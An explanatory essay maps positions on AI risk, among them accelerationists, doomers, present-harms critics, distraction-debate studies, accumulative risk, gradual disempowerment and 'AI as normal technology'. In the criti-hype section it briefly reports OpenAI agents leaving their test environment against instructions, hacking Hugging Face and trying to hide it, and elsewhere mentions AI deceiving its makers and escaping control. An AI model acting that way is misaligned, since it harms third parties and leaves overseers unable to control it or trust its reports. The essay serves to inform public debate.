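# Positions on AI risk beyond the optimist and pessimist camps

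## The two-camp story and the questions it merges

Journalists and politicians often divide opinion on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) into two camps. The optimists, also called boomers, boosters or accelerationists, expect AI to do enormous good and want companies to build it quickly. The pessimists, or doomers, fear catastrophe and want governments to slow the work or stop it. Many people with firm views on AI belong in neither camp, including researchers who care most about the discrimination and fraud that AI already causes, executives who build the most advanced systems while warning that such systems could kill everyone, and programmers who think the safest course is to let anyone download the models.

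An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. P(doom) is a person's informal estimate of the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most intellectual work, though definitions differ. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of that work. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. People with a high P(doom) mostly expect alignment to fail in a system too capable for anyone to stop.

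Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is the view that technological progress, including AI, should go as fast as possible with little restraint. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces it to late 2022 and a then-anonymous X account called BasedBeffJezos, whose owner described acceleration as following the "will of the universe", which supposedly favours ever larger and smarter civilisations. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and others spread milder versions. Justen writes that supporters worry that governments will turn regulation into political control, that large companies will use safety rules to crush small ones, and that every delay means deaths AI could have prevented. Fewer people use the e/acc label now than at its peak in 2024, but technology investors around the Trump administration have taken up much of its outlook. Defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, began as a reply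 to e/acc and would speed up protective technologies first.

### How the story spread

In the spring of 2023 journalists still described more than two groups. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) described "various factions" in the industry on 31 March, while an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models was in the news. A Washington Post guide published in April, which ITPro Today ran as *Doomsday to Utopia*, covered several subcultures and warned that their boundaries were fluid.

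Then, on 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board said Altman "was not consistently candid" with it and explained little more. More than 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to quit, Helfrich recounts in *Casting new light on the war between AI ‘doomers’ and ‘boomers’*, and Altman returned within days.

Press coverage tied Altman's dismissal to ideology, even though the reasons for it were unclear. The next day, Fortune (2023) wrote that the exact cause was still unknown and, in the same sentence, reported a theory that tied it to a schism between accelerationists and doomers. A day later Fortune put Elon Musk at the head of the doomers, although the April guide had mentioned reports that he would start his own AI laboratory. The Economist's *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world*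 also called the board's reasons unclear. The text reprinted by Al Majalla still described the dismissal as the most dramatic sign of a wider divide. It said that doomers think unchecked AI poses an existential risk and want stricter regulation, while boomers play down fears of an apocalypse and stress progress. In Korea, The Asia Business Daily's *Altman Dismissal Crisis as Result of Culture War* repeated this split. The Free Press described the affair as a contest between "two competing visions of the future", with effective altruists, who try to do the most good using evidence and reason, on one side.

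Crikey, an Australian news site, remarked that analysts, lacking information, had "jemmied" the firing into the fight between optimists and doomers. The journalists who made the dismissal a symbol of that fight had also told their readers that they did not know why it had happened. But ideology may well have played a part. A column in Prospect a few months later described several board members as people who believed AI could destroy humanity.

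The two-camp framing is still in use. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a who's who by the news agency AFP, describes "warring camps" with large companies as a cautious middle. It lists Dario Amodei among the doomers, though he runs Anthropic, a leading AI developer, and it omits the researchers who study bias and discrimination. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026), published the same day in September, sets Amodei against Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Eleven days later, McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, told NPR's audience that the debate is "not a clash between two opposing sides".

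Opinion writers can build whole arguments on merging these questions. In *The death of humanity*, Messer (2026) claims that the doomers spent a decade predicting mass unemployment and that in late 2023, when the jobs had not disappeared, the "same people" switched to predicting extinction. Messer, who co-founded an AI company, cites an American unemployment rate between 4.3 and 4.5 percent and a paper in which Anthropic's economists found no detectable aggregate rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers. Employment figures don't show whether people could control a superintelligence, so Messer can count them against the extinction warning only by treating the two warnings as one.

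The dates are wrong too. By Justen's account, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of stopping AI development, was already working in 2001 on how to make AI systems safe. Altman does fit the pattern, since he funded a study of universal basic income and later endorsed a public statement on extinction risk, but one person is weak evidence for a claim about the "same people". Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, at least divides the pessimist camp into AI safety and AI doom.

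### Seven questions on one scale

A line from optimist to pessimist asks each person for a single answer. The people on it are answering at least seven questions.

1. How likely is catastrophe? P(doom) is the usual answer, but a figure means little without a date, a definition of catastrophe and an assumption about policy. Ten percent "if nobody does anything" and ten percent "after all the precautions people will probably take" are very different beliefs.

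2. Which harms come first? AI safety researchers centre on loss of control and catastrophe, AI ethics researchers on injustice and harm from systems already in use. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls the computer scientist Scott Aaronson confessing that he had taken the two terms for near-synonyms until he learned that the communities "despise each other".

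3. How fast will capability and adoption move? These are two speeds, since a model can improve faster than hospitals or courts learn to use it. Critics of AI disagree about capability among themselves. Riley (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, disputes a division by the journalist Casey Newton into people who think AI is "real and dangerous" and people who think it is "fake and it sucks". Both of Newton's groups would land at the gloomy end of a single scale.

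4. Can people repair failures? The roboticist Rodney Brooks expects the dangers to arrive gradually, with time to change course. Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently powerful AI to wipe out humanity, which leaves nobody to make the correction.

5. Who should hold the technology? Possible answers include a few supervised companies, a government, the public, or anyone with a computer. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, describes a group of "AI Populists" whose objection is to the people who control AI and not to the technology. Even shared slogans hide the disagreement. "Democratize AI", Gage notes, means open source and deregulation to Andreessen's firm, and public ownership and access to the populists.

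6. How large are the benefits? The answer sets the price of delay. Moral premises do less here than one might expect: as Prospect tells it, accelerationists think we owe future generations faster progress, while the philosopher William MacAskill starts from a duty to those same generations and arrives at guarding against doom.

7. What should people do now? This is a choice and not a forecast. It depends on the other six answers, and also on what one thinks laws and companies can achieve.

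A person can move from one end of the scale to the other by changing one answer. In 1998 Yudkowsky declared that the "Interim Meaning of Life" was to reach the "Singularity", the point at which machine intelligence transforms the world, as fast as possible. Justen reports that Yudkowsky then tried to work out how to design a benevolent AI but never found an answer that satisfied him. He still believed that AI would transform everything, but he lost confidence that it would go well without such an answer.

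The two-camp story also groups people whose views have almost nothing in common. Doom or Bloom, a website that sorts public figures between those two words, lists Ed Zitron between Daniel Kokotajlo and Geoffrey Hinton. Zitron argues that the AI industry is a bubble selling products that do not work well, while Kokotajlo and Hinton warn that AI may become capable enough to end humanity. The site's makers also have an axis for how much AI will change civilisation, and that sort of question can separate such views.

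### Two people at 10%

A little arithmetic shows how much a bare P(doom) leaves open. Measure everything in points, and let an existential catastrophe cost 100 points, so that each percentage point of risk is worth one point. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe without some policy and *q* the chance with it. Let *h* be the value of the other harms the policy prevents, and *c* its cost, including whatever people lose by waiting for AI's benefits. Someone who simply weighs expected gains against expected losses will support the policy when

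(*p* − *q*) + *h* > *c*

The four people below are fictional, and so are their numbers.

| Person | Policy | *p* | *q* | *h* | *c* | Net gain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ten-year pause | 10 | 4 | 0 | 1 | +5 | For |
| Ben | Ten-year pause | 10 | 12 | 0 | 3 | −5 | Against |
| Carla | Outside audits | 50 | 45 | 0 | 0.01 | +4.99 | For |
| Dev | Outside audits | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.01 | +0.02 | For |

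Ana and Ben both put the risk from AI at 10%. Ana is afraid of a misaligned AI taking control. She thinks nobody could undo that, and that ten more years of alignment research would prevent more than half of the bad outcomes. Most of Ben's 10% is the chance that a hostile government gets superintelligence first. He expects engineers to repair ordinary failures as they appear, and he thinks a pause in his own country would give the rival the lead and raise the risk to 12%. He also expects more from AI in medicine than Ana does, so he thinks waiting would forfeit more benefits. Given these beliefs, Ben should want his country to speed up.

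If Ben adopted Ana's lower cost of delay, his net gain would be −3 and he would still oppose the pause. If he instead kept his own cost but accepted her view of how a pause affects the risk, his net gain would be +3 and he would support it. Likewise, Ana would still favour the pause at Ben's cost but would oppose it on his view of its effect. The effect of the pause is therefore their crux, the question that, if settled, would end their disagreement about the pause.

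Carla's estimate is five hundred times Dev's, but both want a law that makes companies submit new models to outside auditors. Carla hopes the auditors will catch a model that deceives its makers. Dev finds talk of extinction far-fetched and wants somebody independent to catch discriminatory lending tools and voice-cloning fraud. Their agreement depends on what the audits cover. If legislators limit the audits to deception and loss of control, Dev's *h* falls to zero and the law has only costs for him. The same happens to Carla if the audits cover only discrimination and fraud, because her *q* goes back to 50 and her *h* is zero.

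P(doom) still matters because it limits how much any safety measure can reduce the risk. A pause could give Dev at most a tenth of a point of safety, so he would reject one whose downsides came to a full point if it brought him no other benefit. Within that limit, the decision depends on *p* − *q*, the difference a particular policy makes, and people who state a P(doom) seldom estimate this difference publicly.

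### Maps with three groups

Several writers have tried to improve on the two-camp story by adding a third camp. *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, a summer 2023 post on the web forum LessWrong, divides the debate into doomers, boosters and "realists". The doomers, such as Yudkowsky and the physicist Max Tegmark, worry about the end of the world. The boosters, such as Andreessen and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, worry that panic and regulation will deprive humanity of AI's benefits. The realists worry about what powerful people will do with AI, and include Timnit Gebru, who studied bias in AI systems at Google, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell.

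According to the post, two of these groups line up against the third on almost every important issue. Doomers and realists agree that AI poses serious risks and that boosters play them down. Realists and boosters agree that existential risk should not be a big worry now. Boosters and doomers agree that something like AGI could come within a few years, and fault the realists for refusing to see it.

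The author's best example is the 2023 Munk Debate on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, argued that it does, against LeCun and Mitchell. The author at first struggled to reconcile LeCun's and Mitchell's arguments. LeCun described AI as a powerful tool with technical problems that engineers would solve. Mitchell doubted that AI could pose an existential threat in the near term and thought job losses and disinformation mattered more, but anyone sorting the speakers into two camps would have to call her an optimist.

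Part of the claim is true by arithmetic, because three united groups answering a yes-or-no question must either all agree or split two against one. The rest of the claim is that each group is the odd one out on a different question, so no pair can merge into a stable camp. That holds up fairly well for the first two alliances and less well for the one on AGI. LeCun, one of the leading boosters, sides with the realists on that question. He has argued for years that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, will not lead to human-level AI.

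*The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, a September 2023 essay on the site of the security expert Bruce Schneier, also describes three groups, but not the same three as the LessWrong post. Its doomsayers fear extinction and include Hinton and Bengio. Its reformers press for action on racist policing tools, biased hiring software and badly paid data work. Its third group is warriors rather than boosters. They talk about terrorists, criminals and an arms race with China, some from conviction and some for money. The essay argues more broadly that the dispute is also about control, including who gets resources and who is held responsible for harm. This is useful for understanding lobbying, since it explains why the heads of dominant companies might ask for rules that start-ups cannot afford. It is less useful for judging the risk, because a warning about extinction can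 be correct even if it serves somebody's interests.

The two three-way maps, made a few months apart, also group people differently. The LessWrong post puts Klon Kitchen and Michael Lind, who worry about China, among the realists with Gebru, because all three fear what powerful people will do with AI. In the Schneier essay's terms, Kitchen and Lind would be warriors and Gebru would be a reformer.

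One commenter on the LessWrong post raised the more basic objection that concern about extinction and concern about powerful people's use of AI are separate scales, and a person's place on one does not determine their place on the other. Bengio is fairly high on both, Andreessen is low on both, and Gebru is high on power and low on extinction. The commenter put Yudkowsky high on extinction and low on power. Another reader replied that Yudkowsky might care about power as much as anyone but fear extinction more, which is a fair caution against inferring people's beliefs from their priorities. Either way, the two scales allow four combinations, too many for three groups to represent separately.

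The same commenter noticed that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, were missing. All three speak publicly about existential risk while running companies that race to build the technology. To place them, the commenter needed another scale for how hard the risk is to reduce. On that reading, Altman and Yudkowsky roughly agree about the danger and mainly disagree about whether anyone can deal with it.

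The post's author conceded much of the criticism, replying that the three groups were meant to explain the debate to smart friends and family, at some risk of oversimplifying, and that the post should have distinguished positions from people. Mitchell, for example, had acknowledged in an interview that existential risk was possible but ranked it below other problems. Gage, mapping American politics in 2026, needed six factions and still found splits within them, with some AI safety advocates regarding Anthropic as a hypocrite and others as their best hope.

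There is no obvious point at which to stop adding camps. Even with only two possible answers to each of the seven questions, there are 128 possible sets of answers. Probably nobody holds most of them, because some answers naturally go together. Surveys of AI researchers, unlike a list of well-known names, can measure how tightly real opinions cluster.

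## The case for putting present harms first

Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna want governments, funders and journalists to deal first with the harms AI already causes, including discrimination, fraud, surveillance, misinformation and lost work. The position is older than ChatGPT, but it got wide press coverage in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk, published the open letter calling for a six-month pause. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a critique of large language models that Gebru and Bender had written with Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell.

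The four disowned the letter. In their reply, DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they attributed the harms of "so-called AI" to the people and corporations that deploy automated systems, and asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. (DAIR is the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna is director of research.) In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have".

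### Documented harms and the companies behind them

In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Hanna and Bender argue for putting present harms first. They list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through software that manages workers. Unlike human extinction, these harms have already happened, so investigators can identify the people and organizations involved. After a wrongful arrest, for example, they can find the man arrested, the police force that arrested him and the firm that sold the software.

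Writers on the left have since added military cases. Branko Marcetic, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), retells a CNN report about an analyst at a US special operations command who used a chatbot to write up the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot falsely listed parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air when officials discovered where the claim had come from and called the operation off. Strictly speaking, this near miss is a risk rather than a harm, but the risk comes from a system already in use.

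The harms also fall unequally. Hanna and Bender point to heavier policing of Black and Indigenous families, to hate speech in languages other than English, and to the badly paid contractors who label traumatic material so that chatbots don't reproduce it. Some scholars think even the usual list of immediate harms reflects the worries of rich countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes this objection, citing Kenya, which had misinformation wars before large language models existed.

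Someone is also responsible for present harms. A company chose to sell the tool and an agency chose to buy it, so a court or regulator can hold them to account. AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit, bases its whole programme on this accountability. It develops assessments of how an AI system would affect people's fundamental rights. It also tested chatbots before regional elections in Germany and national elections in Switzerland, and found that the safeguards did not reliably recognise and protect regional candidates. In AlgorithmWatch's position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp complain that talking about AGI as inevitable hides these choices. Once people assume that AGI is coming, they ask how to align it and stop asking what kinds of AI they want and who should build them.

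Finally, the critics charge that talk of superintelligence flatters the companies. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, writes that technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), uses the word "criti-hype", which the scholar Lee Vinsel coined for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. A warning that a product could end humanity also advertises how powerful the product is. Müller and Spielkamp add that companies can look responsible by worrying about extinction while giving up little, because they lose nothing if AI stays controllable, and profits no longer matter if it doesn't.

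That reasoning works only as long as the warnings lead to research and not to law. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban the development of superintelligent AI, which would hurt the companies trying to build it. Leigh Phillips describes the bill in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), a reply from the left to the criti-hype argument. He also describes the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Seymour accepts that Coxon means it. As with the Schneier essay's remarks about power, showing who gains from a warning doesn't show that the warning is false.

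Seymour therefore makes a second argument, that a language model has goals only in the sense that a thermostat does. Researchers see a regular pattern in its output, call the pattern a goal, and then treat it as a cause that could produce further goals such as self-preservation. This is a fair warning about vocabulary, but a regular pattern can still do a lot of damage. Phillips recounts how a swarm of OpenAI's agents left their test environment against instructions, worked together to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide what they had done. The harm to Hugging Face was the same whether or not the agents wanted anything. That harm is still far short of extinction, and the incident alone does not show that AI could cause it.

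### Why this is neither optimism nor pessimism about AI's power

People who put present harms first disagree about what AI can do. Hanna and Bender compare large language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls and deny that they can reason. That comparison is hard to reconcile with agents that coordinate a break-in. Müller and Spielkamp say that "highly capable models" urgently need governance and that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously. Marcetic thinks rogue agents deserve investigation but blames today's damage on error-ridden systems that people rush into use. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, says that AI's problems are widespread and multiplying, and that none involves a "digital demon" that kills everybody.

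So the position cannot depend on a low opinion of the technology. Face recognition, for example, leads police to arrest the wrong person when it is inaccurate and lets them track anyone through a city when it is accurate. A civil liberties advocate can object to both without forecasting how good the software will become.

Grossman and Hanna make claims about priority and responsibility, and these claims don't fit on a scale from optimist to pessimist. If they learned that models would be twice as capable in a year, they would have no reason to change their priorities unless the news also persuaded them that people might lose control of AI.

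Putting present harms first is sensible if the chance of losing control of AI is small or if nobody can usefully reduce it yet. The position is weakest on these two conditions. People who hold it without addressing either one are still acting as if at least one were true.

### The distraction argument

Many people who hold this view answer that talk of extinction makes present harms worse. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, said in the institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause* that a focus on hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". *Nature*'s editors agreed in a 2023 editorial, discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, that called for people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The argument has five steps.

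1. Money, expert time, press coverage and legislators' time are limited.
2. Warnings about extinction attract some of each.
3. At least part of what they attract would otherwise have gone to present harms.
4. Present harms get worse, or last longer, as a result.
5. This loss is greater than whatever the attention to extinction achieves.

If all five hold, people should talk about extinction less. Hardly anyone disputes the first two. The third is an empirical claim, and people testing it can easily confuse shares with amounts. A newspaper might run ten stories a month about AI, five of them on bias or fraud. After a wave of extinction warnings, it might run thirty, with twelve on extinction and eight on bias or fraud. The share of stories on present harms would have fallen from half to about a quarter, but readers would see eight of them a month instead of five. The warnings displace coverage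 of present harms only if the number of those stories falls below what it would otherwise have been.

The fifth step compares two kinds of value, and Müller and Spielkamp think the other side has decided the comparison in advance. They object to longtermism, which they define as the idea that far-future effects should dominate decisions. Suppose the future could hold a trillion people and a research grant lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. The expected gain is a million lives, so by this arithmetic the grant is worth more than a programme that would certainly save 100,000 people today. Müller and Spielkamp reply that the probabilities are only expert opinions collected in polls, unlike frequencies measured by tossing a coin many times. They also hold that a person's dignity and rights are not quantities that a big enough number can outweigh.

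Both complaints have force against longtermism, but much less against the estimate of Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who in September 2026 put the chance of AI-driven extinction within a decade above 10%. With more than eight billion people alive now, that means over 800 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. Someone who believes Hubinger's figure can put extinction first without accepting longtermism, provided that some available policy would lower the figure, while someone who finds it absurd can put present harms first without refuting longtermism. The choice depends on how likely catastrophe is and how far anyone can reduce that probability, and the moral weight of future lives matters mainly when the probability is tiny.

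### Do extinction headlines make people care less?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the third step on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in all: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses and methods in advance.

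Each participant in a treatment group saw five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a catastrophic risk, another about its immediate harms and a third about its benefits, while a control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that only the content would differ. In the first and third studies, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third, they rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

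The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. In the first study they also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms, by 0.18 points, whereas those ratings should have fallen if the distraction argument held for the public. The third study found a smaller rise that was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

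One result pointed the other way. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after correction. The third study repeated the test and found a rise of 0.11, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The 95% confidence interval for that result, calculated from the published p-value, runs from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a small fall is still possible, but one as large as the second study's looks unlikely.

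Participants in every group thought AI was both more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and more likely to do so. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes only that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

This is good evidence against one version of the distraction argument, in which people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias. But it comes from five headlines, and the public has been seeing such headlines for years. The main test also had participants rate each risk separately, so they could rate every risk highly, whereas a legislature with limited time or a foundation with a limited budget has to choose among risks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open how institutions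 set their agendas, where funding and expertise go, and what regulators attend to. Gebru and Myers West were mostly talking about these institutional questions.

There is less evidence on institutions. Müller and Spielkamp report that Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in effective altruism, has directed $336 million to AI safety research. They also report that its fellowship programme placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and that Heinrich then became one of the four senators who led the Senate's AI policy forums of 2023 and 2024. This shows that people worried about existential risk had money and access, but not that they drew money or attention away from present harms. The $336 million might otherwise have gone to malaria nets rather than to work on present AI harms, and one adviser's presence in one office is little evidence of what the forums would have discussed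 without him. A proper test would track grants and committee hours devoted to present harms over time and compare them with a plausible estimate of what they would have been without the concern about existential risk. Neither Müller and Spielkamp nor Hoes and Gilardi attempt this.

### Two research communities

Expert attention is easier to trace because researchers publish. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes the popular picture of two hostile camps, Ethics and Alignment, capitalized to mark them as stereotypes. In this picture, people in the Ethics camp see the problems as social and think the hype is unjustified, while people in the Alignment camp see the problems as technical and believe the hype.

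Bristow and colleagues call the split between Ethics and Alignment a false binary. Both groups worry about competitive pressure and weak accountability, distrust technology companies and support many of the same rules. Many people in the debate, including open-source developers and security professionals, belong to neither. Bristow and colleagues still think the two groups disagree, arguably because Alignment sees a real probability of uncontrollable AI while Ethics considers it negligible for the foreseeable future. They also see a difference in values, with Ethics giving priority to the worst off and Alignment to the greatest number of people, including those not yet born.

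Some critics think bridge-building is a mistake. Gebru and Torres argued in 2024 that the values behind much of the drive to build AGI descend from Anglo-American eugenics, and that its supporters use the language of safety to evade accountability. They want engineers to build systems for defined tasks, which can be tested. One can accept that recommendation without accepting their claim about eugenics. Bristow and colleagues similarly suggest separating the general concept of AI safety from particular, objectionable versions of it.

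In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) tested whether the divide between safety and ethics exists in the research itself by looking at who writes papers with whom. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They labeled papers that matched only safety keywords as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and those that matched both as mixed. They then labeled authors based on their papers.

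By their count, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within a group. Had the pure authors chosen partners at random, roughly half would have.

The 83.1% figure seems to cover only the more one-sided half of the field, leaving out the mixed authors, who made up 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics authors' were within their own group. Those rates imply that for every 100 collaborations between safety authors, there were about 77 between ethics authors and 36 between the two groups. Collaborations within a group then make up 177 of 213, or 83.1%, without counting any that involve mixed authors.

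Their other headline figure is weaker. In the abstract, Roytburg and Miller attribute more than 85% of the connections between the fields to 5% of papers, but their results table is about authors. The best-connected 5% of authors are on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. A network with a few very prolific members will show this pattern however its members are labelled. Five steps of co-authorship connect only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with the 21.5% expected by chance, but they connect even fewer pairs of ethics researchers, 15.0%.

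Keyword filters add their own errors. On a hand-labelled test set, the false-positive rate was 41.3% for the safety keywords and 56% for the ethics keywords. The language model then removed most of the irrelevant papers and agreed closely with human checkers, but the pure and mixed labels still depended on keywords. The safety list includes ordinary words such as "testing" and "validation", so a paper on biased hiring software could count as mixed if it mentioned either.

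In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model, GPT-6 Luna, to score 3,555 papers from 1 to 4 on engagement (how seriously a paper deals with the other field's positions) and on integration (how far it brings the two fields' concerns together). Of these, 1,775 came from the two main AI ethics conferences. AI safety has no conference devoted only to it, so the 1,780 safety papers came from an earlier collection and from laboratories and individual researchers. Scores of 1 and 2 counted as low, and the combinations of low and high scores on the two measures give four modes.

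| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | Works within one field |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | Puts both sets of concerns side by side |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | Works on a shared problem and faces the disagreements |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | Tries to discredit the other field |

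Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers the model could read in full. Confrontation is rare in both fields but over four times as common in ethics papers (1.48%) as in safety papers (0.34%). People who know the dispute from social media would probably expect far more confrontation.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define "disengagement" as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tension between the fields, but they measure it by low scores. A paper about a new way to inspect a neural network's internal workings counts as disengaged simply because it doesn't mention fairness. So do papers that mention the other field in passing, which make up 21% of all the ethics papers and 34% of all the safety papers. Most of the 95.4% probably reflects ordinary specialisation.

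The model's classifications were also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 of them and measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found those reasons persuasive, so the later values are not independent checks. Only 100 of the 272 came from the thousands of papers in the disengaged group. If the model had wrongly put 3% of that group there, about 100 papers would be missing from the other three modes, which contain a total of 163.

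Neither bibliometric study measures distraction. Researchers who ignore the other field have clearly not left their own for it, though students and grants could still have gone elsewhere. Both studies do suggest that the two communities may miss problems that lie between their fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote an example from earlier work in which methods for making language models less toxic also biased them against marginalised groups. A safety team that measured only toxicity would have judged those methods successful.

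### Present harms as a route to catastrophe

Some writers reject the choice between present harms and existential risk. In early 2026, Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* criticized the left for largely refusing to engage seriously with the technology. By September, Garrison Lovely was arguing in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* that AI poses existential risks and that managing them means challenging the industry's concentrated power.

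Researchers had already proposed ways present harms could become an existential risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes how today's systems can make other dangers worse. The Chinese ship is an example, since a chatbot's mistake could have started a fight between two nuclear powers without any machine escaping human control.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote the study of the four modes, goes further in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. She calls the familiar scenario, in which a superintelligence causes a sudden catastrophe, *decisive* risk. *Accumulative* risk builds up from smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and the erosion of trust and rights. Society could survive any one of these, but together they weaken the institutions that would normally repair the damage, until a shock that a healthier society could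 have withstood causes an irreversible collapse.

A toy calculation shows why it matters if harm from AI also weakens a society's ability to repair its institutions. Suppose the institutions start with a strength of 100 and AI does 6 points of damage a year. If the society repairs 5 points every year, the institutions lose 1 point a year and last a century. If it repairs 5% of their remaining strength, they also lose 1 point in the first year, but each loss reduces the next repair, and they are gone in year 37. If AI does only 5 points of damage a year, repair keeps up in both cases and the institutions stay at 100.

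One objection is that societies often repair more when things go wrong, as when scandals lead to new laws and crashes lead to safety boards. If alarm strengthens repair faster than damage weakens it, the harms never add up to an existential risk. Müller and Spielkamp propose a similar chain, from rights violations through the erosion of democracy to a failure to coordinate against existential threats. They call it about as plausible as catastrophe from misaligned AI. They concede that empirical research is needed to support their wider claim that longtermists neglect such chains, but the chain itself also needs such research.

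Accepting the accumulative view also creates a problem for people who put present harms first, because it means ranking harms by how much they contribute to collapse. A lending tool that cheats a few thousand poor families is a serious injustice, but it might rank far below a chatbot in a military intelligence unit.

Jan Kulveit and co-authors describe a different mechanism in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create them and pass them on. As AI takes over these roles, ordinary people lose much of their leverage. Competition makes it hard to hold back, because firms and countries that keep humans in the loop fall behind those that don't. The changes also reinforce each other, for instance when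 companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to shape the law. Humanity could lose the ability to direct society even if every AI system did what its operator asked.

One objection is that people can keep control without being useful. Pensioners and shareholders live on legal claims rather than their labour, and a population that owned the AI systems could do the same. If only a few people owned them, the result would be an extreme oligarchy rather than the disempowerment of humanity as a whole. Kulveit and co-authors would answer that legal claims depend on the state, which has less reason to enforce them if it needs neither its citizens' taxes nor their service. Nobody has had the chance to observe how long property and voting rights would survive in such a state.

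## The view of AI as a normal technology

Gradual disempowerment requires AI to take over most of the work that firms and states now need people to do. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect change on that scale to take decades, with more and more people working to control AI in the meantime. Their essay is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they think it will change society through slow human adaptation, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term does not imply that AI's effects will be minor.

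### Methods, applications and adoption

"AI as Normal Technology" separates several steps that forecasts of sudden change tend to treat as one. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models. Companies use them to build applications, such as a code editor that writes programs. People and organisations then adopt the applications and rearrange their work around them. Each step has its own limits on how fast it can happen, so a large advance in methods can take decades to affect the economy.

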